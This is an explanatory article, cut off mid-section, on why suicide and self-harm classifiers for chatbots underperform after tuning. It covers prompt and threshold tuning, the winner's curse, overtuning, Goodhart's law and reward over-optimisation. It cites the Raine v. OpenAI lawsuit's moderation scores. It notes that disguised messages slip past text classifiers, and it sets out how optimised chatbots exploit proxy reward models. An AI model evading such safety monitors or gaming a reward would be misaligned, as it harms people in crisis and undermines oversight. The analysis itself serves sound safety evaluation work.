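# Why automated harm classifiers get worse when tuned against labelled data

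## How classifiers that look for danger in conversations are built and tuned

A harm classifier automatically decides whether a message or conversation shows danger, such as a risk of suicide. Companies that run chatbots depend on these classifiers because no staff could read everything users write. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Developers adjust a classifier until it scores well on examples that people have labelled as dangerous or harmless. It then often does worse on real conversations than on those examples, and the shortfall is hard to see because nobody reads the conversations it misses.

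Explanations for the shortfall differ. Some researchers attribute it to luck in picking the best-scoring version, and others to the tuning itself. Still others blame long conversations that look nothing like the test examples, or labels that never captured danger. Some think ordinary statistical controls would fix much of the problem.

### From a message to a flag

When a user sends a message, the classifier processes it, alone or with earlier turns, and returns either a score or a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, or the score is high enough, the system raises a flag that triggers a further step.

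The response to a flag can be mild. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, explains that a small model scans active conversations on Claude's website, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. The same classifier flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Showing the banner to a novelist does little harm, so a company can show it often.

Other steps require human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. When the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. OpenAI notifies the contact only if the reviewers also see a serious concern, and the short notice includes none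 of the chat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for possible violence. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists pick out accounts and conversations, and trained staff then read them in context, since an automated system can detect a signal but miss the intent behind it.

In both of OpenAI's procedures, people review conversations only after the classifier has flagged them. They can correct false alarms, but they don't see the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed (false negatives) unless somebody looks at those later for another reason. A review team could therefore agree with every flag while the classifier misses half of all crises.

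### A trained model or a prompted one

Developers build the classifier in two common ways, and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests both on the same labels. Its classifiers look for risky behaviour by the chatbot, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, rather than for a user in crisis, but the methods for building them are the same.

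For the trained version, the Microsoft team turned each chatbot response into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The team then fitted a logistic regression for each behaviour. This model multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A correction then brings this value closer to a true probability, and the result is the score. The classifier raises a flag when the score is above a set threshold.

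The prompted version, called an LLM judge, is a general language model used as a classifier by giving it a written prompt. The prompt defines the behaviour and lists exceptions and examples, and the model answers yes or no. Akpinar and colleagues asked the model three times and took the majority answer. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind from Verily, a health technology company. A GPT-type model with an engineered prompt first decides whether a message shows any mental health crisis, then names the type, such as suicide, psychosis or abuse.

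A judge that only answers yes or no has no threshold to move. Developers can sometimes recover a score by comparing how strongly the model leans towards the word "unsafe" and towards the word "safe". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, did this with existing moderation models. If z is the raw value that a model gives each word before it answers, then

*score = exp(z for "unsafe") / (exp(z for "unsafe") + exp(z for "safe"))*

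Adjusting the score threshold works badly when the model is almost always certain. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that reasons before it answers put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless inputs, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. The prompt is then the main thing left to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* that developers often control LLM judges primarily through the prompt.

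### Four measures, and what rarity does to them

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous. Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, which is a property of the traffic and not of the classifier.

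Precision depends on the other three:

*precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))*

When danger is rare, even a tiny error rate on the many harmless conversations produces more flags than the real cases do. Nelson and colleagues, for example, tested the Verily filter on 1,800 simulated messages that two clinicians had labelled. Half the messages were crises of some sort, and about 7% concerned suicide. For suicide, the filter reached a sensitivity of 0.944, a specificity of 0.990 and a precision of 0.875, so one in eight of its suicide flags was wrong.

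Now suppose the true share is 0.15% (an illustrative figure, not one from the Verily team). Out of 100,000 messages, 150 are dangerous. The filter flags about 142 of these and misses 8. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850 messages, which adds roughly 1,000 false alarms. Precision drops to about 12%, or one correct flag in eight, although the filter has not changed.

The Verily team also published a sensitivity of 0.967 and a specificity of 0.978 for the suicide category, again with a precision of 0.875. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the formula then gives a precision of about 6%. But these figures cover only the 898 messages that the filter's first stage had already flagged as crises. The filter made the same 17 false alarms in both counts, but the smaller count spreads them over fewer messages, which lowers specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, rises when cases that were never flagged are left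 out, and this count leaves out three suicide messages that the first stage missed. For a stream of all messages, 12% is the right estimate.

Even the 12% is rough. At least ten of the 17 false alarms fell on messages about some other crisis, and such messages are much scarcer in ordinary traffic than in this test set, so real precision could be higher. On the other hand, the harmless test messages dealt with things like appointments, billing and lab results. Ordinary users also write dark jokes and crime novels. The filter's results on a second source, 794 messages from a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA had published, suggest that this matters a lot. Sensitivity for any crisis barely moved, from 0.990 to 0.982, while specificity fell from 0.992 to 0.859. Nelson and colleagues projected the precision that would follow from each pair of error rates:

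| Share of messages that show any crisis | Precision, error rates from Verily's messages | Precision, error rates from NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.867 | 0.268 |
| 2% | 0.716 | 0.124 |
| 1% | 0.556 | 0.066 |
| 0.5% | 0.383 | 0.034 |

Numbers like those in the right-hand column put pressure on whoever pays the reviewers. The easy remedy is to raise the threshold until the false alarms become bearable, and the price is recall. OpenAI's general moderation model, which the Verily team ran on the same 1,800 messages, sits far towards that end. It raised one false alarm in 900 harmless messages and caught 42% of the crises. (Some of those crises, such as neglect, lie outside what OpenAI built it to detect. On the suicide messages it caught about two thirds.)

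### What a threshold does: the scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Companies rarely publish the scores that their classifiers give to a real person's messages, but a lawsuit has made one alleged set public. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image that Adam sent. It also alleges that the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The original complaint contained the same figures, which Hendrix (2025) quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* on the day of filing.

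Taken at face value, these figures show how the threshold changes the number of flags raised on the same messages. At 90%, the system raises 23 flags over Adam's months of use, and at 50% it raises 181. Reaching 377 requires a still lower threshold, since 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less. A company could show a helpline banner 377 times without much trouble, but it would want far fewer flags if it sent each one to a human reader. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations.

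By the lawyers' count in the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A system that counted each user's flags over time could have detected that rise even if most individual scores were middling. The complaint also alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed the means of his death, scored 0% for self-harm. Lowering the threshold catches items that scored just below it, but it could not have caught this photograph without flagging everything.

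The complaint also cites an accuracy of up to 99.8% in detecting self-harm content, a figure from OpenAI's documentation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it offers almost no reassurance here. If 0.15% of messages are dangerous, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.85% of the time.

OpenAI contests the suit. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers also argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings, The Decoder reported, but the family and their lawyer give a different account. Disguised messages, if there were many, are the kind a text classifier would score too low. In *Our approach to mental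 health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats that needed more context, but it did not address the scores. Families with similar claims were still in court in San Francisco in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued the company. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said, "We're tuning those thresholds so protections trigger when they should." Blocking content is a different task from spotting a user in crisis, but tuning thresholds is the standard remedy for both. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long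 conversations.

### The tuning loop

Tuning means choosing a threshold or a prompt because it scores well on a set of labelled examples, called the tuning set. A held-out set consists of labelled examples from the same source that were not used to make that choice.

For a threshold the procedure is short. FlexGuard, the moderation model that Ding and colleagues trained, gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. To fit it to a new setting, they take a small set of labelled examples, try the thresholds from 0 to 100, compute a measure called F1 at each one, and keep the threshold with the best result. F1 combines precision and recall:

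*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Akpinar and colleagues used F1 to choose thresholds for their stand-alone models, but for one system they took the highest threshold that still caught at least 90% of the labelled positives. Choosing a rule means deciding which mistakes matter, and some critics think the problem starts with that decision.

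Tuning a prompt takes more steps, and a language model now does much of the tuning. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a typical loop, used there to extract facts from medical records. The program runs the current prompt on the labelled examples and computes its accuracy. It collects the failures, which include wrong answers and answers that change when somebody rewords the prompt. It gives these failures to a language model, which writes several new prompts meant to fix them. The program scores each new prompt, keeps the best one if it beats the current prompt, and starts again. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or after several rounds in a row without improvement.

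In an invented example, a prompt tells the judge to flag any stated wish to die. The judge misses a labelled message from a man who has given away his dog because he "won't need him after Friday". The language model then adds a line to the prompt that lists giving away pets or possessions as a possible warning sign. The judge now catches the message and the score goes up, but the new line may or may not help with messages from other people.

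The paper describing that loop calls its labelled examples a "held-out evaluation set", but they are a tuning set, because their scores decide which prompt survives. A reader who sees "held-out" will mistakenly take the winning score as a fair forecast of performance on new conversations.

*From Errors to Rules* (2026) puts the goal of prompt tuning into a formula. With the language model itself frozen, the best prompt π* is the one with the highest expected accuracy A:

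*π\* = argmax A(π)*

Here A(π) is an average over the whole distribution of inputs. Developers cannot compute it because they do not have labels for every input the classifier may receive. In practice, the loop maximises the average over the tuning set, and the prompt that scores highest on those few hundred examples may not be the best one for other inputs.

In most published work, the loop runs once, against a fixed set of examples. *PromptOps* (2026) proposes running it repeatedly as feedback accumulates and the traffic changes. How well this works depends largely on where the feedback comes from. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, their feedback will include many false alarms and hardly any misses, so the prompt will drift towards flagging less.

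The Microsoft study was set up more carefully. A human annotator supplied 2,959 labels on 644 responses. Akpinar and colleagues used 70% of the responses to set thresholds and the other 30% to report final results. On that held-out 30%, the trained model had a recall of 0.742 and a precision of 0.763, while the LLM judge had a recall of 0.779 and a precision of 0.801. They also tested a cascade, in which the judge received only the responses that the trained model passed on, and a flag required both to agree. The cascade cut calls to the judge by 73% and raised precision to 0.860. Its recall was 0.761, slightly below that of the judge alone, as expected, since requiring a second model to agree can remove false alarms but can't add correct flags.

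### Three gaps between the score and real danger

A fair test on held-out examples doesn't show how many people in danger a classifier will catch after release. If we kept its threshold and prompt fixed and measured its recall in four ways, recall would fall in three steps, each with its own name. The four measurements would be on the tuning set, on a held-out set from the same source, on live conversations that people have labelled in the same way, and on live conversations according to whether someone was really in danger, regardless of the labels.

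The selection gap is the score on the tuning set minus the score on the held-out set. The shift gap is the score on the held-out set minus the score on live conversations labelled in the same way. The label gap is the score on live conversations measured against the labels minus the score measured against real danger. Add them up and the middle terms cancel:

*recall on the tuning set − recall on real danger = selection gap + shift gap + label gap*

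In an invented example, a classifier has a recall of 0.95 on its tuning set, 0.91 on held-out examples, 0.78 on labelled live conversations and 0.66 on real danger. The gaps are 0.04, 0.13 and 0.12, which add up to the full drop of 0.29. Any of them can be negative, for instance if live conversations are easier than the test. If a company reports recall on a held-out set, as the Microsoft team did, the reported figure already excludes the selection gap.

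The selection gap is the easiest to measure, because a developer needs only a second batch of labelled examples. To measure the shift gap, experts must read live conversations, including ones the classifier did not flag, and when real cases are rare they must read many conversations to find each one. The label gap is the hardest to measure, because the developer must know what a person really intended or went on to do, and often can't learn this from a chat log.

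The sum is arithmetic, but people dispute how large each gap is and what causes it. OpenAI's admission that its classifier underestimated severity would fit any of the three. The threshold may have done well on the examples by luck, the real conversations may have been unlike the examples, or the labels may have set the bar for "severe" too high. The views that follow differ on which gap matters most. One is that hard tuning can also lower recall on real danger. Showing that requires a comparison with the same classifier before tuning, so no single set of four measurements can do it.

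## The view that a tuned score is inflated by luck

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that the classifier's score was too high from the start and tuning did no harm. On this view, the developer tried several versions and kept the one that happened to score best. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

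Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the problem to social scientists who use language models to label text. Changing the prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, but the winning prompt's score is still biased upward if it comes from the same labelled examples used to choose that prompt. This bias is called the winner's curse. To avoid it, they advise dividing the labels into three parts. Developers revise prompts freely on the first 10–20%, choose from a fixed list of prompts on the next 40–60%, and use the remaining 20–30% only to measure the prompt they chose. The score on that last part is free of the bias, however many prompts were tried. Luck in selection can therefore explain a drop between the examples used to choose a prompt and an untouched held-out set, but not a further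 drop between the held-out set and live conversations.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

A score on a tuning set is a measurement with an error in it:

*measured recall = true recall + error*

The error in a prompt's score depends on which crises ended up in the labelled set. It averages zero across possible sets, so if a developer picks a prompt before seeing any scores, that prompt's score is right on average.

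The highest of several prompts' scores on a tuning set is, on average, higher than the winning prompt's true recall. In any tuning set, the top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best prompt. Over many tuning sets, the best prompt's score averages out to its true recall, so the top score must average at least that much, and more if other prompts sometimes win by luck. The winner's true recall, however, is never higher than the best prompt's.

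Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that all have a true recall of 0.80, and scores them on 50 labelled crises. The standard error of each score, meaning the typical size of its error, is

*√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057*

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the largest of the 20 errors will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero. The winning prompt should therefore score 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.057, or about 0.91. An exact calculation, without the normal approximation, gives 0.90. Any one prompt has a 5% chance of catching 45 or more of the 50 crises, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will. On a fresh batch of crises, the winner's recall will be about 0.80.

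Testing more prompts raises the winner's score, but each extra prompt adds less. The score would be about 0.86 with 4 prompts and 0.90 with 16. Using more crisis examples lowers it, to about 0.83 with 20 prompts and 500 crises. Only dangerous examples count, since recall ignores the harmless ones. Verily's test set had 1,800 messages, but only about 126 of them counted towards recall on suicide.

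In practice the errors are correlated, because the prompts are tested on the same crises and many are rewordings of each other that catch and miss the same messages. If the 50 crises happen to be unusually blunt, all 20 scores go up together. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts can decide the winner. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5 the winner would score about 0.87 instead of 0.91, and at 0.75 about 0.85. A blunt batch still inflates the score the developer reports, but a hard batch is just as likely to lower it.

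### Measuring the inflation in real tuning loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, build a model of this for automatic prompt-tuning loops, which keep the best rewrite if it beats the current prompt. They split the error in two:

*measured gain = true gain + shared error + separate error*

The shared error arises because every rewrite competes with the same current prompt on the same examples. If the current prompt was unlucky on those examples, all its rivals look good. The separate error belongs to each rewrite alone. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains among the rewrites, e the standard deviation of the separate errors, and κ the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are rewrites (1.03 for 4 rewrites, 1.77 for 16). On fresh examples, where the shared error averages zero, the best-scoring rewrite's gain is overstated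 by

*(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where h² = s² / (s² + e²)*

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between rewrites. If all the rewrites are equally good, s and h² are zero and the formula reduces to e × κ, the calculation used for the 20 prompts above. If the true recalls of those prompts instead have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.057, equal to the measurement error, the winner would score about 0.95. Its true recall would be about 0.87, so half of its lead over the average prompt would be real.

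A single attempt can produce the bias too. Suppose a rewrite lowers true performance by one standard error. The program keeps it only when measurement error raises the score by more than that, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors. The recorded result is then an average gain of about half a standard error, even though the rewrite made the classifier worse. Harmful rewrites are common. When Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on a large separate set, only 4 to 39% of those after the first round improved on the current prompt.

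They then ran a larger study, with hypotheses fixed in writing before the first run. Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The tasks were to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77), and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The program chose among rewrites using the same 16, 64 or 256 examples in every round. They measured held-out accuracy on 600 other examples. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

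| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 examples | The same, 256 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 examples, then, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 by 1 to 5. The drop was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, which narrowly missed. Banking77 is also the task most like harm detection, since it involves classifying short messages from customers. With 16 examples, its tuning score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy barely moved, so practically all the apparent progress was luck. (An earlier, smaller experiment had suggested that tuning lowered held-out accuracy on this task, but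 the loss did not recur.)

The model was accurate on average for rewrites that the program accepted in the first round. With 16 examples, its estimate of the overstatement was 9.0 points, and the observed figure was 9.1. It was less reliable for single tasks. On Banking77, its estimate was 7.0 points, but the real overstatement was 12.9. The model doesn't cover later rounds, because by then the program has already used the same examples to choose the current prompt.

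Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two published prompt optimisers. GEPA follows the usual loop but keeps a pool of promising prompts and returns the one that scores best on a fixed set of examples. With 16 examples in that set, the scores implied a gain of 45.0 points on TREC when the real gain was 18.5, and a gain of 22.5 on Banking77 when the real gain was 3.7. With 256 examples, the implied gains were within 4 points of the real ones. The real gains were about the same for both set sizes. Scoring a prompt on 16 examples takes little compute, so GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts with the compute otherwise needed for 9, and the extra search seems to have made up for the poor measurement.

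MIPROv2, which searches a fixed list of proposed instructions, gained less from small sets. On Banking77 with 16 examples, its scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the prompts it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. On TREC, using 256 examples instead of 16 raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

None of these tasks was harm detection, and the figures don't carry over directly. Recall is measured only on the dangerous examples, not on every example as accuracy is. If 7% of a 256-message tuning set concerns suicide, only about 18 messages count towards suicide recall, which makes the set closer to the 16-example runs than to the 256-example runs. However, the standard error shrinks as recall approaches 1. With 16 dangerous messages, it is 0.125 at a recall of 0.50 but 0.054 at 0.95.

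Removing the inflation from the reported gain takes fairly few extra examples. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest prompt on 64 examples the loop had never used. In the 16-example runs, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. A developer who cares about recall would also need 64 unused crisis messages, which are much harder to find than 64 unused messages of any kind.

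### Scoring the procedure instead of the winner

A company that retunes its classifier every few weeks may care less about how well the current prompt performs than about how well its tuning usually works. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the latter as the performance of the tune-then-deploy procedure. This is the score a developer would get on new data after rerunning the same tuning procedure with the same budget and deploying the resulting prompt, averaged over possible tuning sets.

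Their method, SIREN, starts after tuning ends. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes labelled examples that were not used in tuning. A program randomly splits these examples into two halves. It scores every prompt on one half and gives higher-scoring prompts more weight, then scores them on the other half and takes the weighted average. Each split therefore uses separate examples to weight the prompts and to measure them. The program does this for ten splits and averages the results. It also calculates a margin of error by randomly reweighting the examples, without rerunning the tuning.

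The guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, not the full target, because SIREN does not capture how the prompts could differ in a second tuning run. The weights are also very even. Each is proportional to the exponential of the prompt's score, so a prompt that scores 0.90 gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 0.80. The result is close to the plain average of the shortlist, whereas most companies would deploy only the top prompt.

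Xu and colleagues tested eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, with two tuning methods. The winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. But the reference uses SIREN's own weighting, so part of that difference exists because the winner really was better than the rest of the shortlist. They also tried picking a single winner on one half and scoring it on the other, again over ten splits. By that measure, the ordinary winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points too high. An error of this size matters mainly when the tuned prompt and the default are nearly tied.

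### A threshold is harder to overfit than a prompt

Luck has less room to operate when the developer adjusts only a threshold. Once a classifier's scores are fixed, its recall at all the possible thresholds traces a single curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the measured curve can stray from the true one. For n crises drawn independently at random,

*probability that the two curves differ by more than ε at any threshold ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)*

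The limit holds for all thresholds at once, so it doesn't matter how many the developer tried. With 50 crises, we can be 95% confident that measured recall is within 0.19 of true recall at whichever threshold the developer picks. With 500, the margin is 0.06. The actual error is usually much smaller, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same messages. Ding and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 100 for FlexGuard, but these were not 101 independent chances of a lucky score.

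Tuning on a small sample can still give misleading results. Doctors screen for depression with a nine-question form, the PHQ-9, and researchers often choose the cut-off score that works best in their own data. According to *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, small samples from one population often produce different "best" cut-offs by chance alone. Many researchers had taken such differences to mean that particular groups of patients need their own cut-offs. With the full population's cut-off, the small samples gave accuracy estimates similar to the full population's, which suggests that the error comes from choosing a cut-off in each small sample.

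No single curve links one prompt to another. For a list of M prompts that the developer writes before seeing any scores, a similar limit holds with 2M in place of 2. But a program that writes new prompts in response to failures could end up almost anywhere, and the list would have to include every prompt it might have reached. Suppose there are 2^1000 of these, which is roughly what 100 words allow at 10 bits per word. The worst-case margins at 95% confidence are then:

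| Labelled crises | Any threshold, scores fixed | 20 prompts written in advance | Any of 2^1000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.26 | no useful limit |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The last column is too pessimistic, since it treats gibberish and sensible instructions alike. Giving more weight to prompts that a language model rates as likely produces better limits. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) obtained tight limits this way for prompts that steer image classifiers, a field with very large labelled datasets. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) found that earlier limits of this kind were useless below about 1,000 examples, and obtained usable ones by using some of the data to help determine which prompts count as likely. Few developers have 1,000 labelled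 crises, so in harm detection an open-ended prompt search usually needs either fresh examples to check it or a method, such as a reusable holdout, that restricts what the search can learn from its scores.

The threshold's advantage also disappears if the developer used the same crises to write the prompt, because the scores were then not fixed beforehand. In that case, the first column no longer applies.

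### Many gains are real but overstated

A tuned classifier can be better even if its score is inflated. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to improve the prompts of an AI agent that writes reports with citations. On the 24 tasks used to select the winner, the score rose by 0.202. On 500 tasks about other topics, it rose by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. Two further runs produced real gains of 0.130 and 0.112. Tuning improved the agent in all three runs, but a team that trusted the first run's selection score would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

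Lumer and colleagues also checked whether copied answers had inflated the score, since nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers from the training tasks. On questions whose answers it might contain, the prompt raised the score by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics. The copied answers could hardly have helped on the 24 selection tasks either, because those had no topics in common with the training tasks. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample by a noisy judge. The gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs, as would be expected if it were due to luck.

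In another experiment, testing on 24 examples did not reveal which of two prompt rewrites improved accuracy and which reduced it. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tuned a panel of three LLM judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim, which is a yes-or-no judgement about a text, as in harm detection. Two rewritten versions of the panel's prompts each got 16 of the 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original prompts scored 53.3%. The tie is unsurprising because the standard error of a score of 16 out of 24 is almost 10 percentage points. Luck can therefore affect which classifier a company releases, as well as how good it looks.

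Even the 59.2% score includes some luck, because it was the best of seven alternatives on the held-out examples. That version's advantage over the original was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons, although a second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain of 5 points. All the versions, including the original, got the same 49 of the 120 examples wrong.

A developer can estimate in advance how much of a gain luck could have produced. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, use a rough formula for the best of k candidates on n examples:

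*gain expected from luck alone ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)*

Here σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the new and the old score. The formula is generous to luck when k is small. For four candidates it multiplies the standard error by 1.67, where the exact value is 1.03. Giummarra and colleagues applied it to GEPA and to SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if the selection score rises. These are the results, in points, for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and on questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA):

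| Optimiser and task | Gain on the selection examples | Gain expected from luck alone | Gain on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 7.9 | −6.2 |

Only the gain that exceeded the allowance for luck held up on new examples, with the share of correct answers rising from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 problems. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved similarly with GEPA, from 82.8% to 90.4%.

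The winner's curse alone is a poor explanation for Qwen's result with SkillOpt on HotpotQA, where the selection score rose by 15.6 points but performance on new questions fell by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues did not calculate an allowance for luck in that run, but if the noise was similar to DeepSeek's, the gain was about twice what luck alone would be expected to produce. The untuned model's selection score was 62.0, but it scored 82.2 on the new questions, so the two measurements may also have differed in some other way.

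## The view that harder tuning makes the classifier itself worse

A classifier can have an inflated score and still be better than the version it replaced. Some researchers make the stronger claim that, past a certain point, further tuning lowers real accuracy even though the score on the tuning set keeps rising. If they are right, a company that tunes harder may identify fewer people in danger than one that stops earlier.

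Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define the two problems separately. They study the settings of ordinary machine-learning models, but the definitions also work for prompts. What they call meta-overfitting is the selection gap. Overtuning is a real loss, which in terms of recall is:

*overtuning = highest true recall of any version that has held the lead so far − true recall of the current version*

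Suppose a program tries three prompts, and each has the highest score so far on the tuning set. Their scores are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93, and their true recalls are 0.79, 0.85 and 0.82. The final selection gap is 0.11 and the overtuning is 0.03. The last prompt is worse than the second but still better than the first. Overtuning requires some measurement error, since a program with perfect measurements would never pick a worse version. But a large selection gap can exist without any overtuning.

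Tuning sometimes makes a model worse, but this is the exception. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies, leaving out the roughly 38% of runs in which tuning hardly improved true performance at any point. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended up worse than the first configuration tried. The rates varied widely between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of runs lost everything they had gained.

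### Goodhart's law and its four variants

People who expect tuning to do damage often cite Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

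Regressional Goodhart is a more general form of the winner's curse. For example, a judge prompt may score highest on the tuning set because the set happened to contain several messages that suited its wording.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure is no longer correlated with the goal. Ordinary prompts that catch more of the blunt messages in a tuning set probably catch more of the subtle ones too. After many rounds of tuning, a prompt might consist mostly of phrases from the labelled messages. It would score nearly perfectly, but the judge might treat a crisis described in other words as harmless.

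Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Suppose a company estimates precision by how often its reviewers agree with a flag, then starts showing them the classifier's score beside each conversation. Agreement may rise because reviewers defer to the score, even though the flags are no more accurate.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Some users don't want a helpline banner or a call to a relative, and they may write differently once they know that certain messages trigger one.

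These categories are easy to apply after the fact, which is a weakness. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call them candidate analogues, not diagnoses. A drop in recall on live conversations would fit all four. To attribute the drop to one of them, a developer needs evidence of the mechanism, such as proof that users changed how they write.

Goodhart's law also leaves open whether optimising a measure is harmful or just useless. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the strong and weak versions of the law, and prove that which one applies depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by an extreme amount. The options with the highest scores can be bad if such differences are common enough, but if they are very rare, pushing the score higher eventually stops helping without doing damage.

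### Reward over-optimisation

The best-known evidence of real damage comes from training chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that this model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when the chatbot is adjusted too far in this way.

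Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised a GPT-3-type model against each proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

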